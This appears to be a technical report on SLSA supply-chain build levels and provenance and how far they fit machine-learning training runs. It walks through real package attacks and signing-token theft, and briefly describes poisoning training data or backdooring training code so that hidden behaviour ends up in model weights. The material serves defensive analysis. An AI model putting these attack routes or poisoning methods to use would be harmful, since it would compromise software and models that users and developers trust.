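# SLSA build track requirements and how far they apply to machine-learning training

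## SLSA, its build model and its levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is an industry specification for protecting software against tampering on its way from source code to its users. It grades the systems that build programs from source code and specifies what they must record about each build, so that outsiders can later check where a file came from. Google published the first draft in June 2021 and donated the project that same year (Google, 2023) to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a cross-industry group that the Linux Foundation hosts. SLSA is now a community effort within OpenSSF and lists a steering committee of four people, from Google, Verizon, Datadog and the security company Kusari.

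SLSA addresses whether the program people install really came from the code that somebody reviewed. The standard example of this problem is the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network-management software. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, intruders planted a program on the company's build server that waited for compilation to start, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). Reviewing the code in the repository would not have caught this, because the bad file existed only on the build server.

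SLSA defines an artifact as an immutable blob of data. The term mostly refers to software, but the definition also covers the file of weights produced by training a machine-learning model. It is less clear whether SLSA's requirements suit the training process. A package build usually takes minutes and runs unattended, while training a large model takes weeks or months, fails repeatedly, and involves people making changes along the way.

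### The build model

SLSA describes every build as the same four steps, and most of its requirements are hard to understand without knowing those steps. Take papertrim, an invented Python library that two volunteers keep in a public git repository and build on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions. They are about to release version 2.4.0.

1. A tenant invokes the build by giving the platform a set of external parameters. The tenant is the user who defines the build (here, the volunteers), and the model treats tenants as untrusted. External parameters are the top-level inputs that the tenant chooses. For papertrim they are the address of the repository and the tag "v2.4.0".
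2. The platform's control plane reads those parameters, fetches a first set of dependencies (the source code at that tag, for one), sets up a build environment and starts the build inside it. The platform's administrators manage the control plane, and tenants have no control over it.
3. The tenant's own steps run in the build environment. They can do whatever the volunteers wrote into them, including downloading more dependencies, and they end by producing one or more output files. Papertrim's steps run the tests and pack the library into a single installable file.
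4. The control plane writes provenance, a statement of which platform made the file, by what process and from what inputs. SLSA makes this the control plane's job from Build L2 upward.

If papertrim's own build script wrote the provenance, anyone who could change the script could also falsify the record of what it did. The provenance therefore comes from the control plane, which the tenant cannot alter.

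A build platform includes everything that somebody has to trust for the build to run faithfully, including the software, the hardware, the people with administrator accounts and the organizations behind them. A build environment can be a single container, but when a build runs across many machines, they all count as one environment. An attestation is any authenticated statement about an artifact, and provenance is an attestation that describes how the artifact came to exist.

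The build model has no formal category for "source". The reference to papertrim's repository is an external parameter, and the code fetched from it is a dependency like any other. This is convenient for training, because the dataset matters at least as much as the code and it would be hard to decide which to call the source.

The model also assumes that each execution is independent of every other. This is true for papertrim, because building version 2.4.0 requires nothing left over from the build of 2.3.0.

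### The four build levels

SLSA's Build track has levels from L0, which has no requirements, to L3. The table follows the requirements in SLSA's *Build* and the longer specification. Each level includes the requirements in the rows above it.

| Level | What the producer must do | Provenance the platform must generate | Isolation the platform must provide | What the level guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
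| Build L0 | Nothing | None | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | Choose a platform that can reach L1, build in a consistent way, distribute the provenance | Exists: a record that identifies the output by its digest and describes how the platform made it. It may be incomplete and unsigned | No requirement; one person's workstation will do | Mistakes |
| Build L2 | The same, on a platform that meets L2 | Authentic: the control plane generates the record, and consumers can check who signed it | Hosted: every step runs on shared or dedicated infrastructure, never on an individual's workstation | Tampering after the build |
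| Build L3 | The same, on a platform that meets L3 | Unforgeable: tenants cannot reach the signing key or alter the record, apart from a few stated fields | Isolated: nothing influences the build except what the build itself asked for | Tampering during the build |

L1 offers no protection against an attacker, who can write a false record, but it does help catch mistakes. If one of papertrim's volunteers builds a release from a commit that never reached the public repository, the provenance will show it.

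The step up to L2 is smaller than it looks, because the platform must have some control that keeps tenants from tampering with provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for that control. L2's stated aim is to deter people who face legal or financial risk if caught, such as employees who could lose their jobs. Forging provenance at L2 takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one. At L3, an attacker should have to exploit a vulnerability that is beyond most adversaries. The platform must therefore keep its signing keys away from the tenant's build steps and run every build in a fresh environment, which usually requires significant changes to existing platforms, according to the specification. SLSA still recommends L3 for most software releases, but a lot of real software is at L2. For example, when npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, introduced provenance in 2023, SLSA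 described it as Build L2.

L3 requires the platform to guarantee that a well-intentioned build runs securely, but it sets no requirements for the build itself. A papertrim build script that downloads an unchecked program from the internet and runs it can still produce an L3 package.

The producer's column barely changes from row to row because nearly all the extra work falls on the platform. This is by design, since one of the project's guiding principles is to trust platforms and verify artifacts. A security engineer examines a platform once, at some expense, and software can then automatically check any number of packages from it. The expense is easy to justify for a public build service with thousands of projects. It is harder to justify for a company that trains a handful of large models a year on its own cluster, because the examination covers only a few artifacts, though each may be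 worth far more than papertrim.

One of the producer's duties is to build in a consistent way, and verification depends on it. To detect an incorrect build of papertrim, a verifier needs a description of a correct one, which can come from the package's earlier builds or from the volunteers. If a producer builds something only once, there are no earlier builds to use.

### How a verifier checks a package

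Provenance offers protection only when someone checks it, and the check relies on two standard cryptographic tools, digests and digital signatures. A digest is a short value computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file gives a different digest. A digital signature is a value computed from a document using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key and that the document has not changed since.

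Suppose a package registry receives papertrim 2.4.0 with its provenance and acts as the verifier. The registry has already set up its roots of trust, a list that pairs each recognized signing key and platform identity with the highest build level the registry will credit to them. The registry decides that level itself, and it can be lower than the level the platform claims. SLSA's sample configuration includes a platform that claims L3 but gets credit only for L2.

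The registry first checks the signature on the provenance against the keys in that list. It then computes the digest of the uploaded file and compares it with the digest in the provenance, so that genuine provenance cannot be used with the wrong file. Next, it checks that the provenance is in the format it supports. Finally, it looks up the key and the platform's identity as a pair in the list to find the build level, and assigns L1 if the pair is not there.

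This establishes only that a trusted platform built this exact file. The registry still has to compare the provenance with its expectations, which are the values it requires for this package name. For papertrim, it expects the hosted platform the volunteers use, their repository as the source, the usual build type (a field that determines how to interpret the parameters) and external parameters within the normal range. The check should fail if any parameter is unfamiliar.

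An attacker who steals a volunteer's registry password could build a doctored papertrim on a laptop and upload it, but the registry would reject it because no trusted platform has signed provenance for it. Attaching the real 2.4.0 provenance to the doctored file would also fail, because the digests differ. The attacker could instead copy the repository, add a backdoor to the copy and build from it on the platform the volunteers use. The signature would then be valid, the digest would match and the platform would meet L3. Only the repository address would be wrong, and a verifier that stopped after checking the signature and digest would accept the package.

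Where expectations come from matters a great deal, and SLSA leaves this fairly open. The producer can declare them through a protected channel. The package name can be tied to a repository, as in Go, where the name is the repository's location. Or the verifier can accept the first version it sees and raise an alarm if a later one looks different, an approach called trust on first use. SLSA is also flexible about where the check happens. A registry can check at upload, a user's installer can check at download, and a separate monitoring service can check continuously and publish what it finds.

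### From v0.1 to v1.2

SLSA's structure has changed since it began, and older documents use the level numbers differently. *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021), Google's launch post for v0.1, described a single set of four levels. Google modelled SLSA on Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal system it had already run for more than eight years and made mandatory for its production workloads. The lowest level required a fully scripted build with provenance. The highest required two people to review every change and a hermetic build, which has no network access and has every input declared in advance.

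Each level in v0.1 mixed requirements on source code, builds, provenance and general security, so a team with a superb build system but sloppy code review got no credit for the build system. Version 1.0, released on 19 April 2023 (Linux Foundation, *OpenSSF Announces SLSA Version 1.0 Release*, 2023), replaced this single set of levels with separate tracks, though only the Build track existed at that point. Its three levels correspond roughly to the first three of v0.1 without the source requirements. SLSA deferred hermetic builds and the rest of the old fourth level. It described v1.0 as more stable and better defined than v0.1, "but less ambitious", which seems fair. The release also added guidance on verifying provenance. Version 0.1 had explained only how to produce it, although verification stops most of the attacks.

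SLSA (2025) published v1.1, a set of clarifications, in April 2025. Version 1.2 followed on 24 November 2025, according to the project's feed. It returned source code to the specification as a Source track with four levels, the highest of which requires two-person review. Neither track requires hermetic builds. The build levels of v1.2 remain compatible with those of v1.1, so a platform that met Build L3 before the release still does. This compatibility does not extend to a "SLSA 3" label from 2022, which refers to the older set of levels.

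As of early December 2026, SLSA v1.2 is still the current version. Two more tracks are in draft, one for the machines and system images that run builds and one for how organizations take in dependencies.

### What a training run looks like

A machine-learning model is a very large collection of numbers called weights or parameters. Training starts with more or less random weights and repeats one operation a great many times. The program takes a batch of examples from the dataset, measures how badly the model does on them, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training a large language model is far too much work for one computer, so the job runs on a cluster of hundreds or thousands of machines connected by a fast network. Each machine typically holds eight GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. A program called a scheduler assigns machines to each job and starts the job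 on them.

The machines work in lockstep, so one broken GPU can halt all of them. When Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to figures cited in *MoFa* (2025). *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an overview of training reports in which failures took up 56% of the training time of OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model.

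Engineers prepare for failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the complete training state at one moment: the weights, the internal state of the optimizer (the part of the program that calculates adjustments to the weights) and the random-number seeds. After a failure, the system sets the faulty hardware aside and the scheduler assigns machines again. The training program then restarts on all of them and loads the latest checkpoint. The run has to repeat any work it had done since that checkpoint.

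Recovering from a failure takes a while. *FFTrainer* (2025) divides the delay into stages, starting with detecting the failure. The standard library for communication between Nvidia GPUs waits ten minutes by default before timing out on an unresponsive process, to avoid needless restarts. The machines then have to rebuild their network connections, which can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs. Only then can each process load its share of the checkpoint, which takes some tens of seconds. The run may also have to resume on different machines. *ReviveMoE* cites IBM's experience that 2–5% of hardware fails each month and that many of the failures need repair by the vendor, so a long run cannot count on getting a broken machine back soon.

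This report tests SLSA's requirements against one invented training run. The run lasts 60 days on 128 machines with 8 GPUs each, for a total of 1,024 GPUs and about 1.5 million GPU-hours. It saves a checkpoint every hour, or roughly 1,400 in all. It restarts 20 times, which divides it into 21 segments, each running from a start or restart to the next stop. The average segment lasts just under three days.

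Eighteen of the restarts follow failures. That is somewhat lucky, since the Llama 3 failure rate, scaled to this number of GPUs and days, would give about 29. With hourly checkpoints, each failure loses half an hour of work on average, so the eighteen failures add about nine hours of repeated computation, plus recovery time.

People cause the other two restarts. On day 20 the model's error jumps and does not settle, so an engineer stops the job, lowers the learning rate (the size of each weight update) and resumes from a checkpoint saved before the jump. On day 41 somebody finds a batch of corrupt files in the dataset, so the team stops the run again, removes the files and continues with the rest. Neither change was in the configuration the team submitted on day 1.

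The run ends on day 60 and produces its final weights, treated here as a single file for simplicity. SLSA provenance would have to identify that file by its digest.

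## Threats the build levels cover and threats they leave out

### What the attacker wants

A matching digest ties provenance to a file, but the inputs listed in that provenance could still be false. Suppose a build with external parameters P would produce a file with digest X, and a build with different parameters P′ would produce a file with digest Y. SLSA defines the attack it defends against as an attempt to get provenance indicating that a build with parameters P produced the file with digest Y.

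For papertrim, P is the official repository and the tag "v2.4.0", and X is the digest of the genuine library. P′ is the attacker's copy of the repository with a backdoor added, and Y is the digest of the library it produces. If the provenance for Y is accurate, it lists the wrong repository and the registry will reject the library. The attacker must therefore either interfere with the official build while it runs, so that it produces Y, or build from P′ and falsify the provenance so that it lists P.

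This definition assumes that P is good. If papertrim's official repository already contains the backdoor, P produces the bad file and the provenance is accurate, so in SLSA's terms nobody has attacked the build. SLSA's advice to verifiers makes the same assumption. The attacker in that advice can start builds and publish to the registry, but cannot write to the source repository and has no insider access to any trusted system.

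### The lettered threats

SLSA sorts threats by where they occur in the supply chain and labels them A to I. The table uses SLSA's examples.

| Threat | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | SpySheriff, sold as anti-spyware, was itself malicious | Nothing in SLSA |
| B. Authoring and reviewing | A contractor with access to SushiSwap's repository pushed a commit that redirected cryptocurrency to themself | No build level. Source L4 requires a second person to review every change |
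| C. Source code management | An attacker broke into PHP's own git server and added two malicious commits | No build level. The verifier has to judge whether the source platform is secure |
| D. External build parameters | An attacker published a version of The Great Suspender, a browser extension, that did not come from its stated source | Build L1, if the verifier compares the provenance with expectations |
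| E. Build process | SolarWinds | Build L2 against simple forgery; Build L3 against interference between builds and theft of the signing key |
| F. Artifact publication | An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to Codecov's download storage | Build L1 against missing provenance or a wrong digest; Build L2 against edited provenance, through the signature check |
| G. Distribution channel | A researcher ran mirrors of popular registries that could have served malicious packages | The same checks as for F, but the user has to run them |
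| H. Package selection | An attacker uploaded a package with a name similar to browserify's | Nothing for lookalike names; Build L2 and expectations for names copied from a private registry |
| I. Usage | Somebody leaves the default password in place | Nothing in SLSA |

The build levels therefore deal with D to G and part of H. (Readers of the specification should watch the letters. Its chapter on verification still uses I for tampering in transit, which the chapter on threats puts under G.)

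The expectations provide most of the protection against threat D. An attacker might build papertrim from an experimental branch, send the platform custom build steps instead of the ones in the repository, or set a compiler flag that changes what the program does. In each case the provenance accurately records the build, but one value doesn't match the expectations.

The levels differ most on threat E. L2 stops an attacker who controls the build steps from simply declaring a false repository. L3 also protects against more determined attackers, who might break out of a container to reach the signing key, swap source files in another build on the same machine, or leave a doctored tool for the next build.

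SLSA also addresses platforms that let a project's owner log in to a running build to debug it, since the owner could use this access to alter the build. At L3, the login and whatever the owner does through it count as external parameters, so the provenance must list them. The verifier then finds parameters it did not expect and rejects the package.

### Contributors, maintainers and administrators

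SLSA describes three kinds of adversary that a build platform may face, each with all the powers of the one before.

- **Project contributors** can run their own builds on the platform, with any parameters and any code. They can also read the target project's source code, copy it and build from the copy.
- **Project maintainers** can also change the real source code, change how the project builds, and start builds under the project's own identity.
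- **Platform administrators** can also run code anywhere on the platform, alter network traffic, log in to build environments and read the control plane's cryptographic secrets.

Contributors and maintainers are tenants, and L3 is meant to stop both from forging provenance. It does not cover a malicious administrator. An administrator with access to the signing key can sign a false statement that P produced Y, and nothing distinguishes it from genuine provenance. An administrator could also alter a build in progress without using the key, and the control plane might then write the provenance as usual, without recording the change. SLSA gives the example of a platform where on-call engineers can log in to build machines to fix production problems.

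Checking the provenance can't show whether the build platform is trustworthy, because the verifier's only evidence comes from that platform. SLSA leaves this to a human assessment. It suggests asking how many employees have privileged access, whether a second person has to approve its use, and whether there are audit logs. The operator can answer these questions itself or bring in an outside auditor. Each verifier then decides whether to add the platform to its roots of trust.

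Confusingly, the specification also lists insider threats among those L3 prevents. This makes sense for insiders at the producer, such as a papertrim volunteer, who have only a tenant's access to the platform. If a company trains models on its own cluster, the same employee could be an insider at both the producer and the platform.

The SolarWinds attack is a borderline case because the intruders came from outside, but their program was on the build server. SLSA claims only that higher build levels would have made such an attack harder, which seems right. A fresh environment for every build leaves a malicious program fewer places to persist, but if the program got into the control plane, the builds it tampered with would still get valid provenance.

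According to the SLSA specification, forgery at L3 requires anyone except an administrator to exploit a vulnerability "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries". Those capabilities probably now need reassessing with each generation of AI models, since a capable model could help people who lack the skill to find such an exploit themselves.

### What else falls outside the levels

Build L3 does not protect against bad source code, because the build platform builds whatever the repository contains. The Source track helps by requiring review, but even its top level does not address a reviewer who approves changes without reading them, two trusted people who collude, or a harmful change that looks harmless.

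The build levels don't protect against a dishonest producer. The makers of SpySheriff, a malicious program sold as anti-spyware, could have met Build L3. With open-source software, provenance at least helps people find the source code and inspect it. SLSA has no solution for closed-source software from a malicious producer. Its guidance is for consumers to rely on other reasons for trust, such as the producer's legal and reputational incentives.

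**Lookalike names.** An attacker can register "papertrin" to catch people who mistype "papertrim". Because the attacker owns the papertrin repository and can build from it on a good platform, the package can have flawless L3 provenance even though the victim asked for the wrong one. SLSA does address a related attack called dependency confusion, in which an attacker takes a name that a company uses on its private registry and registers it on a public one. If the company builds its internal packages at L2 or above and checks their provenance at installation, the impostor will fail the check.

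**Dependencies.** SLSA levels are not transitive, so a package's level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies. Papertrim can be at L3 and include a library that somebody compiled on a laptop with no provenance. SLSA keeps the levels independent so that all projects can start at once. If L3 required every dependency to be at L3, a project would have to wait for all its direct and indirect suppliers, and work would begin on the least risky components.

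The attack on event-stream, a JavaScript package, illustrates the drawback of this choice. The attacker controlled a minor dependency and published a malicious version of it without changing its public source code. The dependency's own provenance would have exposed the mismatch, but not the provenance of packages that included it. The same problem affects build tools. SLSA describes a tampered copy of tar, the standard archiving program, that inserts a backdoor into every program it packs. The final package's provenance would still be accurate, and the same would be true if the host machine were compromised.

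A verifier can apply SLSA recursively by checking the provenance of each dependency. It will have to stop somewhere, since each compiler was itself compiled by another compiler. It may also miss some dependencies, because even L3 requires only a best effort at listing them.

### Two malicious releases with valid provenance

Two attacks on npm packages in 2026 produced malware with valid provenance. Both took advantage of trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts a workload identity in place of a stored password. A workload identity is a short-lived credential that the build platform issues to a running job. This leaves no long-lived password to steal, but as Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, points out, it also means that a compromised workflow can publish a malicious release. (A workflow is the file of build steps that GitHub Actions runs.)

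OpenAPI React Query Codegen generates code for web applications and had about 671,000 downloads a month. On 28 August an attacker published ten malicious versions of it without stealing a password. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) traces the attack to the project's release workflow, which ran whenever anyone commented "npm publish" on a pull request, a proposed code change that any GitHub user can submit. The workflow fetched the proposed code and installed its dependencies, and the installation ran a script the attacker had included. Because the script ran inside the release job, it could obtain the job's publishing credential and publish any version the attacker wanted.

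The ten versions appeared over about 20 minutes. Somebody reported the attack publicly partway through, and the attacker began a second batch 45 seconds later.

Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten compromised releases had valid provenance. Sharma's *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* (2026) shows that the provenance listed GitHub Actions as the platform and the repository's own release.yml as the workflow. Both details were correct, since the attacker's code did come through a run of that workflow on GitHub Actions. The code entered during one of the workflow's own steps, which makes it a dependency in SLSA's terms, and dependencies are the part of the provenance that may be incomplete.

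A verifier that checked only for this repository and this workflow would have accepted the malware. One that also checked what triggered the build might have rejected it, because the project's normal releases started when a maintainer pushed a version tag, and the malicious ones started with a comment. Sharma also found no reviewed source release that matched the packages.

L3 would have stopped some of this attack, because on an L3 platform the attacker's script could not have obtained a credential to sign arbitrary releases. However, the workflow also published pull requests as test versions by design, and L3 does not forbid a project from publishing strangers' code. npm's built-in provenance still reaches only L2, as SLSA (2026) noted in a post about a similar attack on the TanStack packages in May.

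The second case, on 9 September, involved a smaller package called @dforge-core/dforge-mcp. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it, drawing on an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. An attacker controlled the maintainer's GitHub account for 105 minutes and could push code directly to the main branch. CloudSEK could not establish how the attacker gained access, but suspects malware on a developer's machine. The attacker edited three lines so that any push to the main branch would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended. The first malicious release would not install. The second contained GHAPPIER, a single line of code that started a chain of downloads ending in remote control of the victim's computer. That release was the package's latest version for about 35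 minutes.

GHAPPIER's provenance revealed more, since it identified the attacker's own commit, where anyone could have seen the change. In SLSA's terms, there was no forgery to detect, because the official repository at its latest commit produced exactly the file that npm received. CloudSEK wrote, "Every action in this report is an authorised action taken with a stolen key." An L3 platform would have issued equivalent provenance.

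The attacker had a maintainer's powers, including write access to the source repository. SLSA's advice on expectations assumes the adversary lacks that access. Source L4 would have helped more here than any build level, because it requires a second person's approval, which one stolen account cannot supply. The case was not unusual. According to Microsoft (2026), attackers used a stolen bot token in July to add malicious commits to AsyncAPI's repositories, and the project's legitimate workflows published the results with valid provenance.

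Calling these cases failures of provenance seems wrong to me as a description of GHAPPIER, where every recorded fact was correct.

### The same threats in a training run

In the invented 60-day training run, P is the code, configuration and dataset that the team means to use, and the output is the file of final weights. The build levels cover several attacks on such a run. For example, someone with access to the storage system might replace the finished weights with a backdoored version (threat F or G). The new file's digest would not match the provenance, and at L2 the attacker cannot write new provenance to fit.

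An employee could also train a second model with extra data and release it as the official one. Accurate provenance would list the extra data, and a verifier with the right expectations would reject the model. To avoid this, the employee would have to forge the provenance, which is threat E. Threat E also includes tampering by another job on the cluster, which could alter a checkpoint shortly before the run loads it. The hypothetical run would be exposed to this at each of its 20 restarts.

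The build levels don't cover poisoned data. An attacker might plant text on public websites, hoping that the team will collect it and that the model will learn some hidden behavior from it. If the team then trains on the dataset it chose, the provenance is correct but the model is still compromised. The levels also don't cover a backdoor that the owner of the training code writes into it, such as a few lines that secretly add examples to each batch. This is like the GHAPPIER case, except that the harmful behavior ends up in the weights, where a reader can't find it by looking for the offending line.

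The other exclusions also apply to machine-learning training. A team that starts from somebody else's model takes on a dependency, and the team's own L3 provenance would not show that the earlier model was poisoned. The build levels don't cover a user downloading a model with a lookalike name or a cluster administrator altering the weights in memory during the run.

Whether the build levels cover tampering with training data depends on what the provenance records. If it includes a digest of the dataset, nobody can swap files after approval without causing a mismatch. But if it records only the storage address, somebody can change the files there and every recorded value will still look right. L3 permits recording only the address, because it requires a complete list of external parameters, such as the address, but only a best effort at listing the artifacts that the build fetched.

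The definition also causes problems when nobody is attacking. If the invented run's provenance listed only the configuration from day 1, omitting the lower learning rate and the files removed later, it would attribute the weights to P when P′ produced them. An honest team would then have accidentally created the same false record that SLSA's attacker wants.

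## Provenance that the platform's own users cannot forge

SLSA's rules on who writes the provenance are meant to stop tenants from deliberately falsifying it. Build L2 requires the provenance to be authentic, and Build L3 requires it to be unforgeable. The difference isn't obvious from the names, because the platform normally signs the provenance at both levels.

### Authentic and unforgeable

Authentic provenance lets a consumer confirm which platform issued it and that nobody has changed it since. SLSA recommends, but does not require, a digital signature from a private key that only the component generating the provenance can use. The control plane has to generate the contents itself from data it gets directly from the platform, and there must be at least a weak control to stop tenants from tampering with the provenance.

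For unforgeable provenance, the platform must keep the signing key, and any other secret that authenticates provenance, in a secure store that only the build service's account can use. The environment that runs the tenant's steps must have no access to these secrets. The control plane must generate or verify every provenance field, with a few exceptions. It must also list every external parameter, whereas at L2 it may miss some. L3 adds no new fields, so a build's provenance could have the same contents at both levels.

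An attacker who builds a backdoored copy of papertrim's repository on the volunteers' platform needs the provenance to list the official repository's address instead of the copy's. At L1, the attacker's own build script may write the provenance, so the attacker can change the address with one line of code.

At L2 the control plane fills in the source repository's address from the request that started the build, and the build script can't edit it. But the platform might run its signing program on the same machine as the build, with only a container between them. An attacker who can escape the container can copy the signing key and sign a statement that a backdoored file came from the official repository. The platform still met L2, because it did have a control in place. All projects on the platform share the key, so the attacker can forge provenance for the others too.

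At L3, the build cannot reach the signing key. Escaping the container would still be a security problem for the platform, but it would not give the attacker a key to sign provenance with.

### Why tenants may report the digest of their own output

SLSA lets tenants supply only the provenance fields that L2 does not require, such as the list of resolved dependencies, and the names and digests of the output files. Platforms should document which fields come from tenants.

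SLSA does not consider the first exception a problem, even though the digest ties the provenance to a file. Its list of threats includes a forged output digest, with the mitigation given as "None; this is not a problem."

Suppose the genuine papertrim 2.4.0 has digest X. The attacker's build, running from the copied repository, falsely reports that it produced X. The provenance then links X to the attacker's repository, so the registry rejects it for having the wrong source. The attacker could have made the same report true by adding a build step that downloaded the genuine file and saved it as the output.

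The more worrying case is the reverse, where the provenance lists the official repository next to Y, the digest of a backdoored file. The false digest has to come from a build that the control plane started with the official parameters. Only code running inside that build can report its digests, and that code could instead write the backdoored file as the real output, in which case the platform would record Y correctly. An attacker who controls the build steps therefore gains nothing by lying about the digest.

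This argument depends on keeping builds apart. If one build could report digests on behalf of another, the exception would be a serious hole.

The exception for dependencies is harder to defend on these grounds, because a tenant who misreports a dependency changes what a verifier believes about the inputs. SLSA allows this because it requires only a best effort at listing dependencies. The risk is small for Papertrim, since its repository and tag are external parameters, which the control plane records itself. The risk could be much greater for a training run, because its dataset may appear only as a dependency.

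### Keeping the key in the job or in the control plane

The simplest design gives the job a private key and has the last build step sign the provenance. Every earlier step, and any code those steps download, can also read the key.

Signing in the job also lets the tenant's machine determine what the provenance contains. On GitLab, which hosts code and runs builds like GitHub, the runner (the program that executes jobs on the build machine) can write the provenance. GitLab offers this as L1 and has a separate component for signing the result. In a record of its design decisions, GitLab concluded that attestations made in the runner cannot meet L3, because the control plane has to generate and sign them.

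The alternative is to sign from outside the job. Tekton's *Supply Chain Security* describes how Chains does this for Tekton, an open-source build system:

1. The tenant's steps run as usual, without a signing key.
2. Chains, a separate program on the same cluster, watches for the run to finish.
3. It takes a snapshot of the platform's record of the run and converts it to a standard provenance format.
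4. It signs the provenance and stores it.

Chains can sign with a key management service. Such services often keep keys in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures internally and never releases the key. An intruder who takes over the control plane then can't steal the key, but can have the module sign false statements while the access lasts, because the module can't check whether a statement is true. Tekton (2025) proposes protecting the signing secret with confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it.

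SLSA also recommends signing methods that help people detect a stolen key. One is a transparency log, an append-only public list of signatures, where papertrim's volunteers could spot an entry they didn't expect. SLSA suggests a timestamping service when a public log is unsuitable. A company training an unreleased model would probably need one, because a public log could reveal when its training runs started and finished.

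GitLab is moving to such a design. In *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, Mishaev, GitLab's engineering director for supply chain security, explains that after the job ends, GitLab's backend writes the provenance from its own records of the source, commit and runner, then signs it. The job never receives the credential needed to do this. Mishaev says this adds 30 to 90 seconds per pipeline in a naive version and about 15 seconds in a tuned one. GitLab's *SLSA level 3 provenance attestations* still lists the feature as an experiment that is not ready for production use.

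### GitHub's route from L2 to L3

GitHub Actions avoids long-lived signing keys by using Sigstore, an open-source signing project. Sigstore's Fulcio service issues certificates for keys that exist only briefly. Each certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular job, which GitHub defines as a group of steps that run on one machine.

Engineer in Tokyo's *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations* sets out the basic procedure, which runs as a step in the build job:

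1. The step asks GitHub for an identity token, which is the workload identity of that job. GitHub fills in details such as the repository, commit, workflow and triggering event, and signs the token.
2. The step sends the token to Fulcio. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature and returns a certificate that contains many of the same details.
3. The step writes the provenance, signs it with the private key that matches the certificate, and uploads it to GitHub's attestation store.

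GitHub's *Artifact attestations* rates this arrangement, used by itself, at Build L2. Engineer in Tokyo explains that it does not reach L3 because everything happens on the same virtual machine as the tenant's build steps, which might obtain the private key and sign their own provenance.

A malicious build step could rewrite the provenance but not the certificate, because Fulcio signed the certificate using details from GitHub. GitHub's verification command checks the repository against the certificate without relying on the provenance's contents, so the certificate is effectively the provenance. Some people call this "L2+". Its weakness is that any information missing from the certificate comes only from the build job, which could falsify it. Engineer in Tokyo gives the example of workflow inputs, the values someone enters when starting a workflow. An attacker could use one to alter the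 build without leaving a reliable trace.

To reach L3, GitHub recommends a reusable workflow, which is a workflow that other workflows can call. Its jobs run on separate virtual machines from the caller's. GitHub has published two versions of this advice:

- GitHub's step-by-step instructions move the build steps into the reusable workflow, which also signs the provenance.
- A post on GitHub's blog leaves the build where it was. The reusable workflow only signs, and the caller sends it the name and digest of the file.

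GitHub presents both as L3, but they protect against different things. When the reusable workflow only signs, the build steps never share a machine with the key, which meets the requirement. The caller reports the digest, which the output-digest exception allows. However, the workflow will sign for any digest it receives, and the project can still build the file any way it likes.

Moving the build into the reusable workflow gives a verifier more information, because the build steps come from a known and perhaps carefully reviewed file. But the signing key may then be in the same job as the compiler, the package installer and whatever code they run. A worked example from October, *GitHub Actions上で証明書を付与するサプライチェーン構築* (songmu, 2026), puts checkout, compilation and signing into one job of a reusable workflow and describes the result as L3. The reusable workflow is in the project's own repository,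 so a maintainer can edit it. It's hard to see how this setup keeps the secrets away from user-defined steps. The calling workflow can't change the steps while they run, which is the best defense of the L3 label, but this is weaker than what SLSA requires.

A reusable workflow could build in one job and sign in another, which would keep the benefits of both versions. This would be somewhat less convenient because, as Engineer in Tokyo notes, passing files between jobs is more complicated.

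Whichever version a project uses, the verifier has to check which workflow signed the provenance. GitHub's instructions also give the calling workflow permission to request identity tokens, so one of its own jobs might obtain a certificate and sign something. According to GitHub's *About reusable workflows*, the token for a job in a reusable workflow identifies the called workflow, so a verifier can distinguish that job's signature from one made by the caller's own jobs. GitHub's verification command has an option to require a specific signing workflow. If papertrim keeps its reusable workflow in its own repository and the registry checks only the repository, the registry could accept provenance from the L2 arrangement as L3.

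According to SLSA, consumers of such a package no longer have to trust each developer, but they do have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow. This is a real improvement when a security team maintains one workflow for hundreds of projects, but it changes little if papertrim's two volunteers maintain their own.

### The identity token matters as much as the key

With Sigstore, an attacker who can get the identity token doesn't need to steal the private key. If a platform keeps its signing key in a hardware module but leaves a valid token in the job's memory, an attacker can create a new key pair on any computer, send the token to Fulcio, and receive a certificate as valid as the genuine one. The attackers who compromised the TanStack packages in May 2026 took a token from the memory of a release job and used it to produce valid attestations.

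SLSA's L3 requirement covers any secret material used to authenticate the provenance. The signing key is only an example, so a platform that protected the key but exposed a token used for the same purpose would fail the requirement.

A stolen token is less powerful than a stolen platform key because it works only for statements that match the details GitHub put in it. An attacker who steals a token from papertrim's release job cannot use it to get a certificate for another project, but can still get the certificate they want, one that names papertrim's repository and workflow.

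Protecting the token means separating it from every program that might run untrusted code, including the tests. Chainguard, a company that sells hardened container images, builds each package in a small virtual machine and tests it in another. In *This Shit Is Hard*, an account of the company's system, Manning says this makes an attacker who compromises a build "less likely" to reach the identity credentials outside the virtual machine. Manning considers ordinary containers too weak a barrier for this purpose.

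Protecting the key and token does not prevent malicious code in the official build, as the GHAPPIER release showed. Mishaev's test for L3 is whether a fully compromised build job can still produce a trusted attestation. No platform, including GitLab's, would pass a literal reading of that test, because the backend signs an attestation for whatever the job produced. A fairer test is whether the job can choose what the attestation records about its source, parameters and platform.

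### What the control plane can observe of a training run

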